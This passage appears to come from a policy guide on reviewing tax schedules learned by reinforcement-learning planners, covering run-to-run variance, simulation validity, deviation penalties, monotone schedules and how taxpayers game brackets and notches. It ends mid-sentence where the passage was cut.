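Now suppose the firm takes more care when mistakes cost more. Economists often model this with a formula in which a larger advantage makes the better option more likely to be chosen. With one plausible setting of that formula, the firm picks the fairer price 55 percent of the time at a rate of 11 percent, and welfare is 68.1. At a rate of 30 percent, it picks the fairer price 98 percent of the time, and welfare is 75.9. Welfare then rises slowly towards 76.5 as the rate increases to 100 percent.

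Two reasonable assumptions about how firms make mistakes therefore lead to rates at opposite ends of the range. A minister who defends a 90 percent penalty may unknowingly be defending a programmer's assumption about pricing errors.

Differences between firms can help more. Suppose three firms each earn 100 at a score of 0.65, and moving to 0.85 would cost them 10, 15 and 60 respectively:

| Rate on the lower bracket | Firms that move | Average welfare |
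|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 65.0 |
| 11% | one | 64.1 |
| 16% | two | 67.8 |
| 40% | two | 62.6 |
| 61% or more | all three | 60.9 |

This time the ministry has a best rate, just above 15 percent. That is enough to move two firms, and a higher rate would take more from the remaining firm for no benefit. There is a best rate because the remaining firm stays in the bracket and pays. In the 2024 market, firm C also stays in the middle bracket and pays, so the training probably supports the middle rate better than the two rates below it.

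### What agreement between runs proves

A seed is the number that fixes all the random draws in a training run. Researchers usually test a result by repeating the training with different seeds. Zheng and colleagues did this in 12 settings, combining six versions of their wood-and-stone economy with two objectives. They trained five or ten planners in each setting and measured the distance between every pair of schedules.

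The median distances given earlier, 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 between settings, correspond to gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every bracket. A random pair from the same setting would be closer together than a random pair from different settings about 98 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that training produces a similar schedule each time it is run on the same simulated problem. It doesn't show that the simulation resembles a real economy, because all the runs in a setting share the same map, skill levels and formula for how much workers dislike effort. If that formula is wrong, ten planners can produce similar rates that are all wrong.

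Details as small as where two workers live can change whether high earners face higher or lower rates than low earners. In some versions, water divides ten workers into two groups, and only one side has both wood and stone. When the two most skilled workers lived on that side, the planner that maximised equality times productivity set lower rates on incomes from 204 to 510 coins than on incomes up to 84. The order reversed when they lived on the other side.

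Different planners can also learn similar rates without evidence for them. The planners in the 2025 fairness tax study all had an incentive to stay near the same prior schedule, so their rates would tend to be similar in brackets that no firm ever reached.

Disagreement between planners is more worrying when their outcomes differ as well as their rates, as happened in the TaxAI simulator. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* compared learned taxes with and without a basic income, using 22 seeds. With a planner that aimed for both growth and equality, the change in GDP per person from adding the basic income was typically only about 6 percent as large as the change from switching seeds. The paper suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes depending on the seed. If so, an average schedule could describe a regime that no planner learned.

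The paper addresses this by comparing the two policies seed by seed. This narrowed the 95 percent interval for the effect on wealth inequality from [−0.097, +0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027], enough to conclude that inequality fell. The technique takes little work and is useful for comparing policies, but a ministry can't use it to choose which of the 22 schedules to print.

### How many runs are enough

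*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calculates how many runs a researcher needs to show that an improvement is real. With a typical spread of 5 points between runs, a researcher needs 16 runs of each version to confirm an improvement of 5 points, 44 for 3 points, and about 99 for 2 points. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of runs.

The same kind of calculation casts doubt on one comparison in the 2024 fairness tax study. The planner that could change its rates every period reached a welfare of 2.06, compared with 1.78 for the planner that set a schedule from firms' data. If the reported standard errors of 0.15 and 0.09 were calculated across 20 runs, the study would have needed about 60 runs of each planner to detect a difference of that size reliably. Thibodeau and colleagues also write that they show "the best results" on welfare,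 so a reviewer should ask which results they chose from.

Results from only a few runs can look better or worse than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the margin of error averaged about 90 percent of the mean score with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. It also warns that a few runs may happen to be alike and so understate the true variation. Tax simulations may be more or less variable than those tasks, but the 2025 fairness tax study used only five seeds. Its welfare results barely differed across seeds, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.003. The paper gives no standard errors for the rates, which can vary even when welfare is stable. In the one-firm example, welfare is 76.5 in every run that crosses the threshold, whatever the penalty.

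The tax studies are careful by the standards of some other fields. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 44 did not sufficiently consider variation between runs, including 38 that did not discuss it at all.

More seeds reduce only one kind of uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which studies programs that learn to act in small simulated worlds, distinguishes variation between training seeds, variation between test maps, and chance during testing. Reducing these takes more seeds, more maps and more tests, respectively. In the AI Economist, the setting made much more difference than the seed, so training another hundred planners on the same map would give a more precise average for that map but wouldn't reduce the larger uncertainty due to the setting.

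### From the simulation to a real economy

In their 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues hoped that simulators could produce policies "with the potential to transfer well to the real world". They were more cautious in 2022, although they had adjusted the simulation so that incomes under US federal tax rates roughly matched actual US incomes in 2018. Matching incomes is a sensible start, but different assumptions about effort and skill could produce the same incomes under one tax and very different incomes under another.

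Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the critique because the simulated workers adapt to every new tax. This is an advantage over a model with fixed behaviour. However, the workers adapt according to invented costs of effort, which the researchers set partly so that workers would have to be strategic about earning income. Whether real people would adapt the same way is still unknown.

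*EconGym* (2025) argues that policies learned in narrow simulators, including the AI Economist, have difficulty generalising. EconGym is a broader platform, with more than 25 economic tasks, so its developers have an interest in making this argument. Adding pensions, banks and markets can expose a planner to more of the ways people respond to tax, but it also adds more assumptions to check.

Using real data helps, but the benefit shrinks outside the period that researchers fitted. Mi and colleagues adjusted their simulation to match the US economy from 2015 to 2019. This reduced the error by 45.1 percent on the simulated paths used for fitting and by 33.0 percent on new paths for the same years, but by only 16.8 percent for 2020 to 2025. The simulation, which started from 2014 data and had no information about a pandemic, also missed the fall in output in 2020. When the researchers imposed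 a temporary cut in working hours for 2020, the simulation predicted that hours would rebound by 5.33 percent the following year, close to the actual 5.24 percent.

The simulation was much less accurate about individual households. Its error in predicting changes in their hours was 94 percent of the normal spread of those changes, only slightly better than assuming everyone's hours change by the average amount. Yet the planning system's 8.89 percent gain in simulated GDP came with a 13.29 percent increase in total hours. Individual errors can cancel in the total, so the GDP figure could still be about right, but it depends on a response in hours that the household data do little to confirm.

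No historical data exist for a tax that nobody has tried. Mi and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their simulation with an established economic model of government borrowing. Both predicted that early borrowing would raise consumption and reduce investment, but the simulation predicted that output would rise by 0.098 percent, while the established model predicted that it would fall by 0.489 percent. The researchers say the comparison cannot establish which model is correct. A ministry likewise cannot tell whether predictions about a new tax schedule are correct until it runs a trial.

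A tax ministry can find out beforehand how much the rates depend on each doubtful assumption. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), which presents a fast simulator for macroeconomics, provides a good template. The paper varies how much households differ in the productivity of their capital, using 11 values with ten seeds each, for 110 runs. If the ministry tested three assumptions this way, with five values each and ten seeds per setting, it would need 150 runs to vary one assumption at a time, or 1,250 to test every combination.

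### Figures to demand beside each rate

A reviewer should ask for three figures next to every rate in the schedule.

**Occupancy** is the share of taxpayers in the bracket after they adapt to the schedule. For a marginal rate, the ministry should also give the share of taxpayers above the bracket, since they pay the rate too. The number of training examples in the bracket also helps, because a bracket that is empty now may have been occupied earlier in training.

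**Spread across runs** is the range of rates that separately trained planners chose. The standard error of the average is a poor substitute because it shrinks as the ministry adds runs, even if the planners still disagree. Zheng and colleagues' standard deviations for their rates don't isolate this spread either, because they combine disagreement between planners with each planner's year-to-year changes.

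**Sensitivity to assumptions** is the range of rates that planners choose when the ministry changes the doubtful parts of the simulation. The ministry should also rerun the simulation with the printed rate moved by ten points and report how much the score falls.

For a five-bracket fairness tax, the result might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Fairness score | Rate | Firms in the bracket | Range across 20 runs | Range under other assumptions |
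|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 70% | none | 15–100% | 10–100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 55% | 0.2% | 15–95% | 10–100% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30% | 25% | 27–33% | 10–55% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15% | 25% | 13–18% | 12–20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2% | 50% | 0–4% | 0–5% |

The 15 percent rate has reasonable support, at least within the range of assumptions the ministry tested. The 30 percent rate is easier to misjudge. Many firms pay it and the planners agree closely on it, but a different assumption could cut it to 10 percent or raise it to 55, so the ministry needs to identify and defend the assumption behind it. Instead of 70 percent, the ministry would do better to print "any rate above 10 percent" and ask parliament to choose.

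## Decide how far to simplify the schedule

Where training cannot determine a tax rate, a ministry could set it using a simple human-written rule and keep the other rates close to that rule. The resulting schedule would be easier to read but might score lower on the planner's objective, so the ministry should measure the difference before choosing it.

The most obvious simplification is to use fewer brackets. Under a whole-base tax, this makes the jumps in tax rate between brackets bigger. If rates fall evenly from the least fair firms to the fairest, a table with 20 brackets has jumps of 5 percentage points, and a table with five has jumps of 20. With five brackets, a firm that earns 100 would owe 20 more if it scored just below a boundary than if it scored just above, so small errors in measuring its fairness score would cost it more.

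A ministry can also rule out certain schedule shapes, limit how often rates change, or restrict the planner to a formula that people can read. Thibodeau and colleagues (2025) kept 20 brackets and penalized the planner for departing from a simple schedule.

### A planner tied to a hand-drawn schedule

The simple schedule is the prior schedule, in which bracket b out of B has a rate of 1 − b/B. With 20 brackets, the rates run from 95 percent for the least fair firms down to zero for the fairest. In training, the planner maximises

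welfare − λ × Σ_b |τ_b − (1 − b/B)|

The second part, the deviation cost, is the sum of the distances between each rate τ_b and its prior value, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Moving one rate by 5 percentage points and another by 10 gives a deviation cost of 0.15 × λ. If λ is zero, the planner can choose any table, and if λ is large enough, it returns the prior schedule unchanged. Thibodeau and colleagues compare this to an expert who takes a policy that specialists already understand and adapts it to a particular market.

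The method was tested in simulated US markets for health insurance and consumer credit, with two insurers and five lenders. Each market has 1,000 consumers, of whom 200 have high incomes, 520 middle incomes and 280 low incomes. Firms charge each group its own price, and poorer customers cost more to serve. Poorer people are the most sensitive to price in insurance but the least sensitive in credit, because richer borrowers can pay cash or borrow against a home.

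The planner sets one tax table, the firms adjust their prices until none would gain by changing again, and the planner then receives its score. It doesn't plan for later years, so the result is a fixed table. Thibodeau and colleagues leave taxes that change over time to future research.

### What the simulated markets showed

The study compares the learned schedule against no tax, the prior schedule, and a cartel in which the firms set prices together. It reports after-tax profit as a fraction of what the cartel earns. Welfare is profit times market fairness.

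| | Profit | Market fairness | People who buy nothing | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurance** | | | | |
| No tax | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% | 0.572 |
| Prior schedule | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% | 0.575 |
| Learned schedule | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% | 0.633 |
| Cartel | 1.000 | 0.851 | 33.5% | 0.851 |
| **Credit** | | | | |
| No tax | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Prior schedule | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
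| Learned schedule | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Cartel | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

The study's headline result, a rise in fairness of up to 16 percent over the free market, comes from the credit market. In insurance, fairness rose by 9 percent, and the prior schedule achieved all of that gain without any learning.

The learned schedule's welfare was 10 percent higher than the simple prior schedule's in insurance and 22 percent higher in credit. The insurance figure may overstate the loss from keeping the prior schedule, because insurers charged similar prices under both schedules and the gain may mostly be a tax cut for them. The objective ignores tax revenue, so such a cut raises the score even if the treasury loses as much as the insurers gain. A legislator who values the revenue might see little or no loss in keeping the prior schedule for insurance.

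For credit, the prior schedule scored lower than having no tax, so a simple rule can make things worse by the planner's measure. But it left the fewest people without a loan. Under the learned schedule, fewer low-income people went without a loan than in the free market, but more middle- and high-income people did. A legislator who cares mainly about access to credit could reasonably prefer the simple rule despite its lower score.

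The cartel has the highest welfare in both markets, although at least a third of people buy nothing. Thibodeau and colleagues include it as an upper limit on profit and don't recommend it, but its score is a good reason to look at all the columns before deciding that a simpler schedule loses too much.

### Rates the planner left alone

With an absolute-value penalty on deviation, a rate stays at its prior value unless moving it raises welfare by more than the penalty. Suppose there are five brackets and ten firms, each earning 100 before tax. Six firms are in the middle bracket, and any fairer price would cost them more than half their profit. The other four earn the most at a price that already puts them in the top bracket. Market fairness is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.2 per percentage point of deviation (λ = 20).

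Cutting the middle rate by one point raises average after-tax profit by 0.6 and welfare by 0.54. This is more than 0.2, so the planner keeps cutting until the rate reaches zero:

| Fairness score | Firms | Prior rate | Welfare gained per point cut | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | 40% | 0.54 | 0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
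| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0% | already zero | 0% |

The planner found only the middle one of these five rates. The designer chose the 80, 60 and 20 percent rates, and the planner kept them because changing them would have gained nothing. If the deviation cost had been 0.6 per point, the planner would have kept the designer's middle rate too, and all five rates would have been the designer's choices.

An absolute-value penalty on distance from the prior tends to produce a few larger changes, which are easier to list and discuss. If the penalty rose with the square of the distance, very small moves would add almost nothing to it, and every occupied bracket's rate would probably shift a little. Even with the absolute value, a neural network's rates may land close to the prior instead of exactly on it. A ministry could round those rates back to the prior and rerun the simulation to check that nothing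 important changes.

A rate may stay at its prior value because its bracket is empty or because the benefit of changing it is slightly smaller than the deviation cost. To tell which, an analyst can lower λ and retrain the planner several times. If the rate moves to a similar new value each time, the deviation cost was holding it in place. If it ends up at a different value each time, training probably provides little information about it, as with a penalty that no firm pays.

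Thibodeau and colleagues set λ to 100 for insurance and 10 for credit. They give no reason for the difference and do not report testing other values. On the scale of the results table, moving a single insurance rate by one point would add a deviation cost of 1, which is more than the learned schedule's welfare of 0.633. The planner did move some rates, so training must have measured profit in larger units, and the published figures don't show how strongly the deviation cost limited these changes.

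The choice of λ matters for accountability because whoever sets it partly decides the result. A ministry could draw the schedule it wanted, set a high λ, and announce that an AI system had confirmed it. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* summarises an outside assessment that the company commissioned of its later pandemic work. The assessors warned that officials might adjust a simulation's parameters until it produced the outcome they wanted, and that a simulation gives policies "a veneer of precision and objectivity". A reviewer should ask who drew the prior schedule, who chose λ, and which other values they tried.

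### Fairer firms should not pay higher rates

The schedule in the example would also penalise the conduct that the tax is meant to encourage. A firm with a score of 0.59 pays nothing, but if it improves to 0.61, it pays 20 percent of its profit.

A monotone schedule, in which the tax rate never rises as the fairness score rises, prevents a fairer firm from facing a higher rate. This matters more for a fairness tax than for an income tax with marginal rates. If the marginal income tax rate falls from 40 to 20 percent at some income, someone who earns more still pays more tax in total. But a fairness tax applies one rate to the whole base, so a single rate out of order can raise a fairer firm's entire bill.

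Thibodeau and colleagues tied their planner to a monotone prior partly to preserve this property. They write that higher fairness should "generally" not lead to higher rates, and the qualifier is needed because a deviation cost does not guarantee it. In the example, the deviation cost keeps the schedule from being monotone. Welfare is 90 whether the rate in the empty fourth bracket is 20 percent or zero. Cutting the rate to zero would make the schedule monotone but add 4 to the deviation cost, so the planner leaves it at 20 percent.

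A ministry can guarantee a monotone schedule by changing what the planner chooses. The planner picks a rate for the fairest bracket, then a step of zero or more for each bracket below it. Each bracket's rate is the rate of the next fairer bracket plus its own step, up to a maximum of 100 percent. A fairer firm can then never face a higher rate than a less fair one, however badly the training goes. In the example, this does not reduce welfare.

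Requiring that rates never fall as income rises also leaves far fewer tables to search. With five brackets and rates in steps of five percentage points, it cuts the number of possible tables from about 4.1 million to 53,130. With the AI Economist's seven brackets, it would cut the number from 1.8 billion to 888,030.

Thibodeau and colleagues' 2024 planner had no deviation cost in its reward, so it had no monotone prior to stay close to. Whatever the training method, a reviewer should check all 19 boundaries in a 20-bracket table for monotonicity, which takes a minute.

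### The claim that the schedule is easy to interpret

Thibodeau and colleagues (2025) describe the learned policy in their abstract as "both transparent and easily interpretable". They infer this from how close the planner is to a simple schedule. They did not ask officials, firms or members of the public to read the schedule, so the study does not measure how well anyone understood it.

The inference is reasonable up to a point. Someone who knows the prior schedule can remember the learned one as a straight line with some exceptions, and two exceptions are much easier to remember than 20 unrelated rates. A minister can also justify the prior in one sentence, by saying that firms pay less as they serve consumer groups more equally. The exceptions still need reasons of their own, because the deviation cost only ensures that each one raised the planner's score by enough to offset the penalty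 for deviating.

The study also makes the exceptions hard to examine. It charts the learned rates without listing the numbers, and it describes the simulator as open-source although, according to a footnote, the code will be released only after acceptance. A reader can try to work out the insurance rates from the results. After-tax profit was 10 percent higher under the learned schedule than under the prior. If pre-tax profit was the same, the insurers must have paid an average rate of at least 9 percent under the prior. A cut from 10 percent to about 1 percent, for example, would produce that increase.

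However, when the researchers trained a planner to maximise only fairness, both insurers scored 0.947, and the prior rate at that score is 5 percent. Abolishing a 5 percent tax raises after-tax profit by only about 5 percent. Either the insurers had lower scores under the prior schedule, or their profit before tax also rose under the learned one. The published figures don't show which, but a list of 20 rates with each firm's score would have.

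### Simple rules and slow changes in the pandemic study

In their 2021 pandemic study, Trott and colleagues simplified the planner itself. They argue that a real policy should be simple enough for people to accept and should not change too often or too dramatically, for example by doubling a tax rate.

The study simulates the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. from March 2020. Tighter restrictions slow the spread of infection but raise unemployment. The federal government chooses one of 20 subsidy levels, up to about $55 per person per day, and these subsidies make unemployment easier for states to bear. Each government maximises a weighted sum of a health score, which falls with deaths, and an economic score, which rises with output.

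Under the study's log-linear rules, a state chooses restriction level j, one of ten, with probability

exp(b_j + Σ_k w_kj × x_k) / (the sum of the same expression over all ten levels)

Here x_k is an input such as the number of infections, w_kj is its weight for level j, and b_j is the state's leaning towards that level. The researchers also allowed a state to change its restrictions at most once every 28 days and the federal government to change its subsidy only every 90 days, which gave the federal government six decisions in a 540-day training run.

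Under the learned rules, federal welfare in the simulation was 4.7 percent higher than under the policies governments actually used, and 33 of the 51 states and districts did better. Deaths were considerably lower, but unemployment was higher on average. The learned rules benefited from hindsight because the researchers fitted the simulation to data from all of 2020. They describe this hindsight as a stand-in for expert knowledge and do not endorse using the learned rules in the real world.

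Even a log-linear rule can contain many numbers. The states share about 110 weights (11 inputs times ten levels), and another 510 numbers represent their individual leanings. The federal planner receives ten kinds of data for every state. If each of those inputs has its own weight for each of the 20 subsidy levels, the planner's rule has about 10,000 weights. The study discusses weights in detail only for the states' smaller rule. An official who hears that a planner uses a "simple linear rule" should ask how many numbers it contains.

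The results show that simple, slow-moving rules could beat the real policies in this simulation. The researchers did not train a more complex planner for comparison or remove the limits on change, so the study doesn't show whether doing either would have improved the results, or by how much.

### Measuring what simplicity costs

Zheng and colleagues suggest that their income tax results show a trade-off between simplicity and social welfare. Their planner's mix of rising and falling rates scored higher than the rising US federal rates and the falling Saez rates. They expect a mixed schedule to be harder to explain, and leave measuring the trade-off to future research.

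Their comparison is weak evidence about simplicity itself. The US rates came from a different economy, and the Saez formula leaves out the effects of trade between workers. Neither is the best rising or the best falling schedule for the simulated economy. Measuring how much worse a rising schedule performs would require training one planner that can choose only rising rates and another that can choose any rates, then comparing them. A simpler schedule that doesn't respond to current conditions may work just as well in this economy, since Gasztowtt and colleagues' planner did just as well when it had no information about what was happening.

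In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) also suspect that there may be a fundamental trade-off between a system's power and its transparency. They describe researchers who gave a planner no memory so that its policy would be easier to describe. The planner divided a shared fund among four players, some of whom started with more money than others. It paid players according to how much they contributed relative to what they started with, and withheld money from those who gave relatively little. Players preferred it in votes to several alternatives designed by people. A restricted planner can therefore do well, but this comparison doesn't show how well one with a memory would have done.

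For a schedule with a deviation cost, a ministry can measure the trade-off by training the planner with several values of λ, including zero. Thibodeau and colleagues compared their learned schedule with the prior, so their study shows what the planner gained from being allowed to depart from it. Without a run at zero, it doesn't show what the planner lost by having to stay close. With made-up numbers for a 20-bracket schedule, a complete comparison might look like this:

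| Deviation cost | Welfare | Rates that differ from the prior | Boundaries where a fairer firm pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Low | 99 | 5 | 1 |
| Medium | 97 | 2 | 0 |
| So high that nothing moves | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Most legislators would probably give up one point of welfare to have 15 fewer rates to explain. Removing the last two exceptions would lose another seven points, which seems worthwhile only if those exceptions are very hard to justify. The ministry should train several planners at each value, because a difference of one point could easily come from chance. Each row should also include profit, fairness and the number of people who buy nothing, since the credit results show that these can move in different directions.

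### The case for the simpler table

A minister with this comparison could choose the table with two exceptions, give a committee the reason for the general rule, explain the exceptions, and report that the table scores 3 percent below the best one found. The best-scoring table has 20 rates that need separate explanations, and in six places it charges a fairer firm more. If changing one doubtful assumption in the simulation moves the scores by 10 percent, a 3 percent advantage is a weak reason to accept those problems.

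The strongest objection to the simpler table is that its 3 percent loss was estimated only in simulation. Real firms may respond differently, and the loss could be much larger. The ministry can partly test this by simulating both tables under each set of doubtful assumptions. If the simpler table always loses about 3 percent, the minister's figure is fairly reliable. If it loses 30 percent under some assumptions, the minister needs a good argument that those assumptions are wrong.

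An average loss can also fall mostly on one group. A 3 percent loss might mean slightly lower profits for every lender, or that many low-income people can no longer get a loan. A committee would judge these very differently, so the minister should be ready to say who loses. In the simulated credit market, the prior schedule scored 6 percent below having no tax, but someone defending it could point out that more people got loans.

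## Test how taxpayers will respond to published brackets

Taxpayers and their accountants will search a published table of brackets and rates for places where a small change in earned or reported income lowers the tax bill. A ministry should find those places before it publishes the table.

### Moving income between years

High earners in the AI Economist reduced their total tax by earning a lot in one year and little in another. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than evasion because the workers cannot hide income from the planner. It appeared under the learned schedule and the Saez tax, but not under the US federal rates.

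The difference comes from the shape of the schedules. Here is a made-up schedule that, like the learned one, has its highest rate in the middle:

| Income in coins | Marginal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 30% |
| 10 to 40 | 10% |
| 40 to 160 | 50% |
| 160 to 510 | 10% |

Suppose a builder earns 320 coins over two years:

| | Tax under this schedule | Tax under the US federal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 160 coins each year | 132 | 65.1 |
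| 40 coins one year, 280 the other | 84 | 77.9 |

Under the made-up schedule, the builder saves 48 coins in tax by earning unevenly. The builder earns 120 fewer coins in the lean year, when they would have been taxed at 50 percent, and 120 more in the good year, when they are taxed at 10 percent. Under the US rates, the same pattern raises the builder's tax by nearly 13 coins.

When rates only rise with income, moving income from a low-earning year to a high-earning year never lowers the rate on it, so uneven earnings can't reduce the total tax. If the rate falls at any bracket boundary, someone who earns around that amount can reduce their total tax by alternating between low-earning and high-earning years.

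The builder's tax saving reduces the revenue that all the workers share. In an economy of four workers with equal shares, each receives 12 coins less, so the builder gains 36 coins overall and the other three lose 12 each.

The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most revenue overall, and its reported gains over the Saez tax already include the effects of gaming. Gaming is therefore not a decisive objection to the learned schedule. But a published table could make gaming easier than it was in the simulation, where workers could not be sure of next year's rates. If the table were fixed in law, a builder would know exactly how much they could save by delaying an invoice until January, an option most salaried employees do not have.

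### Stopping just below a threshold

Whole-base rates give taxpayers a different incentive, because the tax bill jumps at each boundary, as in the fairness tax. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studies Pakistan's income tax, which at the time applied a single rate to all of a person's income. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* presents a later version of the study, using about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009.

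For a self-employed person, the tax rate on all income rose from 10 to 12.5 percent once income passed 500,000 rupees. Someone who earned exactly 500,000 kept 450,000. Earning one more rupee added 12,500 to the tax bill, and the person had to earn about 514,286 to keep 450,000 again. Anyone who earned an amount in between could have worked less and kept more by stopping at 500,000.

Many people did report incomes just below the thresholds. The study excluded incomes reported in round thousands, because people tend to report round numbers regardless of the tax. Among the remaining self-employed people, the number of extra taxpayers just below each threshold from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number normally found in a 500-rupee band of income.

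Even so, most people did not respond. Between 51 and 86 percent of the self-employed people whom the study expected to find just above those thresholds were still there, although they would have been better off earning less. Among wage earners, the share was about 90 percent. Some people may have misunderstood the tax. About 15 to 30 percent of self-employed people just above a threshold entered a tax bill that didn't match their income, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those just below one.

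The response also grew over time. Among self-employed people who filed every year and did not report round thousands, the share in the ranges just below the thresholds rose from 25.2 percent in 2006 to 32.0 percent in 2009. A ministry that judges a new table by its first year could therefore underestimate how many taxpayers will eventually cluster below its thresholds.

In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax calculation that in effect replaced each jump in the bill with changes in the marginal rate. Kleven and Waseem found that the clustering disappeared where a jump had been removed. The increases in marginal rates sometimes produced slight clustering, but it was not statistically significant.

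This is a strong argument for marginal rates in an income tax. The brackets of a fairness tax divide a score instead of the profit being taxed, so the nearest equivalent is a rate that changes smoothly with the score, such as one minus the score.

### When the threshold measures conduct

A fairness score is harder to verify than an income, and taxpayers may be able to improve it without changing what they do. The closest real example is a Chinese tax cut for firms that invest in research and development. Since 2008, qualifying firms have paid a 15 percent tax on profits instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a firm must spend at least 3, 4 or 6 percent of its sales on research, depending on its size, and meet several other conditions. A large firm with a profit of 100 pays 25 if its research spending is 2.9 percent of sales, but can pay 15 if it is 3 percent.

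Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that firms clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at the other two. In 2011, reported research spending among firms in the affected range rose by about 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones. But they estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled from other spending. Other administrative costs fell sharply at the threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

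The tax cut produced real research as well as relabelling. A fairness tax could have similarly mixed results. An insurer could lower its prices for a neglected group, which is what the tax is for. It could also sell that group a very cheap policy that covers almost nothing, and its score would rise because the score counts purchases.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to keep thresholds. In their model, a smooth tax credit encourages research more cheaply when firms have little incentive to relabel, but a threshold can work better when relabelling is common, because the tax office can concentrate its audits on fewer firms. This is a serious argument against replacing a fairness tax's brackets with a smooth rate, but it may not apply there, because Chinese firms had to apply for the lower rate and pass a special audit, whereas every firm in the market would need a fairness score.

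Firms can also keep the same score and reduce the profit that the rate applies to. In Costa Rica, the rate on a firm's profit rises when its revenue crosses a threshold. *Corporate Taxation under Weak Enforcement* (Bachas and Soto, 2021) found that firms facing a higher rate reduced their revenue slightly but increased their costs considerably. For each 1 percent fall in the share of profit that firms could keep, taxable profit fell by 3 to 5 percent. The simulated firms in the fairness tax studies choose only their prices, so they cannot respond this way. A planner trained on them would overestimate both the revenue from a high penalty and the pressure it puts on firms to change their prices.

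### Firms that learn where the line is

If a government publishes both the brackets and the formula for the score, firms can use a computer to test a price before they charge it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates what might happen when rules become this easy to calculate. It models a general legal limit on risky conduct, with penalties for breaking it, rather than a tax.

Each simulated market has 80 firms, which learn over 240 periods. A firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Strategies near the limit cost the firm less and harm consumers more. Firms learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful rivals. He compared five kinds of regulation, each with 30 random seeds:

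| Regulation | Share of firms just inside the legal line | Consumer harm | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rules with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Regulator trained by reinforcement learning | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Rule churn measures how much the regulator changes its rules. All figures come from the last 30 percent of each run, after the early experimentation.

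With machine-readable rules, more firms moved close to the line and harm increased. Firms' measured scores clustered even more than their conduct, with the share just inside the line rising from 0.281 to 0.403. Part of that rise occurs because a clearer rule makes it easier to see where firms already are. When He made the measurement more precise but changed nothing else, the share of firms whose conduct was near the line was only 0.376. Most of the change in conduct therefore came from other features He gave machine-readable rules, such as faster adjustment by firms and more copying of rivals.

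Ordinary updates reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on clustering, because many firms moved to the new line. The learning regulator, which could tighten or relax the limit, audit more or less, or change nothing, did better on both measures but produced about 13 times as much churn as ordinary updating. Firms and courts would struggle with rules that changed so often. He suggests that the regulator may have had too little training and that its objective did not fully account for the value of stability, and he doesn't conclude that learning regulators are always unstable. The AI Economist's objective has no penalty for changing rates, so a ministry that plans to let its planner keep resetting them should measure churn too.

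### The design that did better

The anti-gaming design proposed by He adds to ordinary updates by partly randomising which firms to audit and by triggering a review when a rough, partly delayed measure of actual harm looks bad, even if the firm is within the legal limit. The expected number of audits stays the same.

In smaller tests with 12 seeds, most of the benefit came from the check on harm, which looks at outcomes as well as scores. Harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random audits and 0.197 without the check on harm. Spending a third more on audits instead of adding either feature left harm at 0.196.

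For a fairness tax, the equivalent check would measure the share of each group that buys from no firm. If scores rise but just as many poorer people remain uninsured, the regulator should look at what firms are offering them. He recommends that such a check lead to a review, with notice and reasons, instead of automatic liability. He also wants to limit randomness to the choice of whom to inspect, so that the law itself is never hidden.

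Under the design, the share of firms using strategies close to the line fell only from 0.868 to 0.802, and one of these strategies, shifting into loopholes, became slightly more common.

The simulation uses assumed values for the cost and harm of every strategy instead of estimates from a real industry, and it leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay. It shows that these assumptions are enough to produce gaming, but it doesn't predict how much gaming a real market would have. Some results also depend on what counts as close to the line. When that band was almost twice as wide, the gap between vague and machine-readable rules shrank from 0.045 to 0.012, and the anti-gaming design no longer reduced clustering.

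Vague rules had the lowest harm in the table, but He does not recommend them. A tax could hardly use them, because every firm needs to know what it owes.

### Let simulated taxpayers adapt to the printed table

Before publication, the ministry should put the exact table into the simulation and let the simulated taxpayers adapt to it. Training the planner doesn't provide this test if the published table averages, rounds or simplifies the learned schedule, because the taxpayers never adapted to that table. Zheng and colleagues (2020) did something similar for their comparison taxes, training the simulated workers for a further 400 million steps under each one, including the fixed US rates.

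The test could go like this:

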